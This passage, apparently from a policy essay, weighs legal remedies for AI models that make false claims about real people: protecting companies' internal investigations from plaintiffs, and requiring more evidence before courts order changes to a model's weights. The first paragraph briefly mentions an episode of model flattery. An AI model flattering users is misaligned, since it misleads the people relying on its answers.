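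Companies may also need some legal protection when they look for the cause. If engineers investigate Marsh's complaint and write that the same error probably affects thousands of people, the next plaintiff could use that memo to show what the company knew. American evidence law limits the use of later fixes to prove fault, but it does not generally protect the investigation behind them. OpenAI wrote detailed accounts of the flattery and the goblins, but has never properly explained its name filter. Fear of litigation is one possible reason, but the filter is also harder to write about because it involves accusations against real people.

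A law could therefore stop plaintiffs from using a company's internal analysis to prove fault if the company promptly gave it to a regulator and acted on it. This proposal is also an inference. One objection is that companies would label every embarrassing document an investigation, so the protection should not cover the complaint, the false outputs or what the company did about them, all of which Marsh would need for her case.

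### Who decides what the model should forget?

Every remedy that requires changing a model's weights also gives more power to people who want to suppress something true. A politician could demand that a company remove an accurate report of a conviction from its model, and a company facing a penalty might agree without checking whether the report is true. Removing the report from the model would affect users everywhere, whereas a company can limit an output filter to one country. The Turkish order against Grok concerned insults to the president. If a court could order xAI to train such statements out of the model, people outside Turkey would lose access to them too.

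One safeguard would be to require more evidence for a change to the weights than for a temporary block. A company could block a statement about a private person as soon as it received a plausible complaint, but a regulator or court would have to find the statement false or unlawful before ordering the company to change its model. This proposal is also an inference, and it would delay the deeper correction. Marsh would probably accept the delay if the block worked in the meantime.
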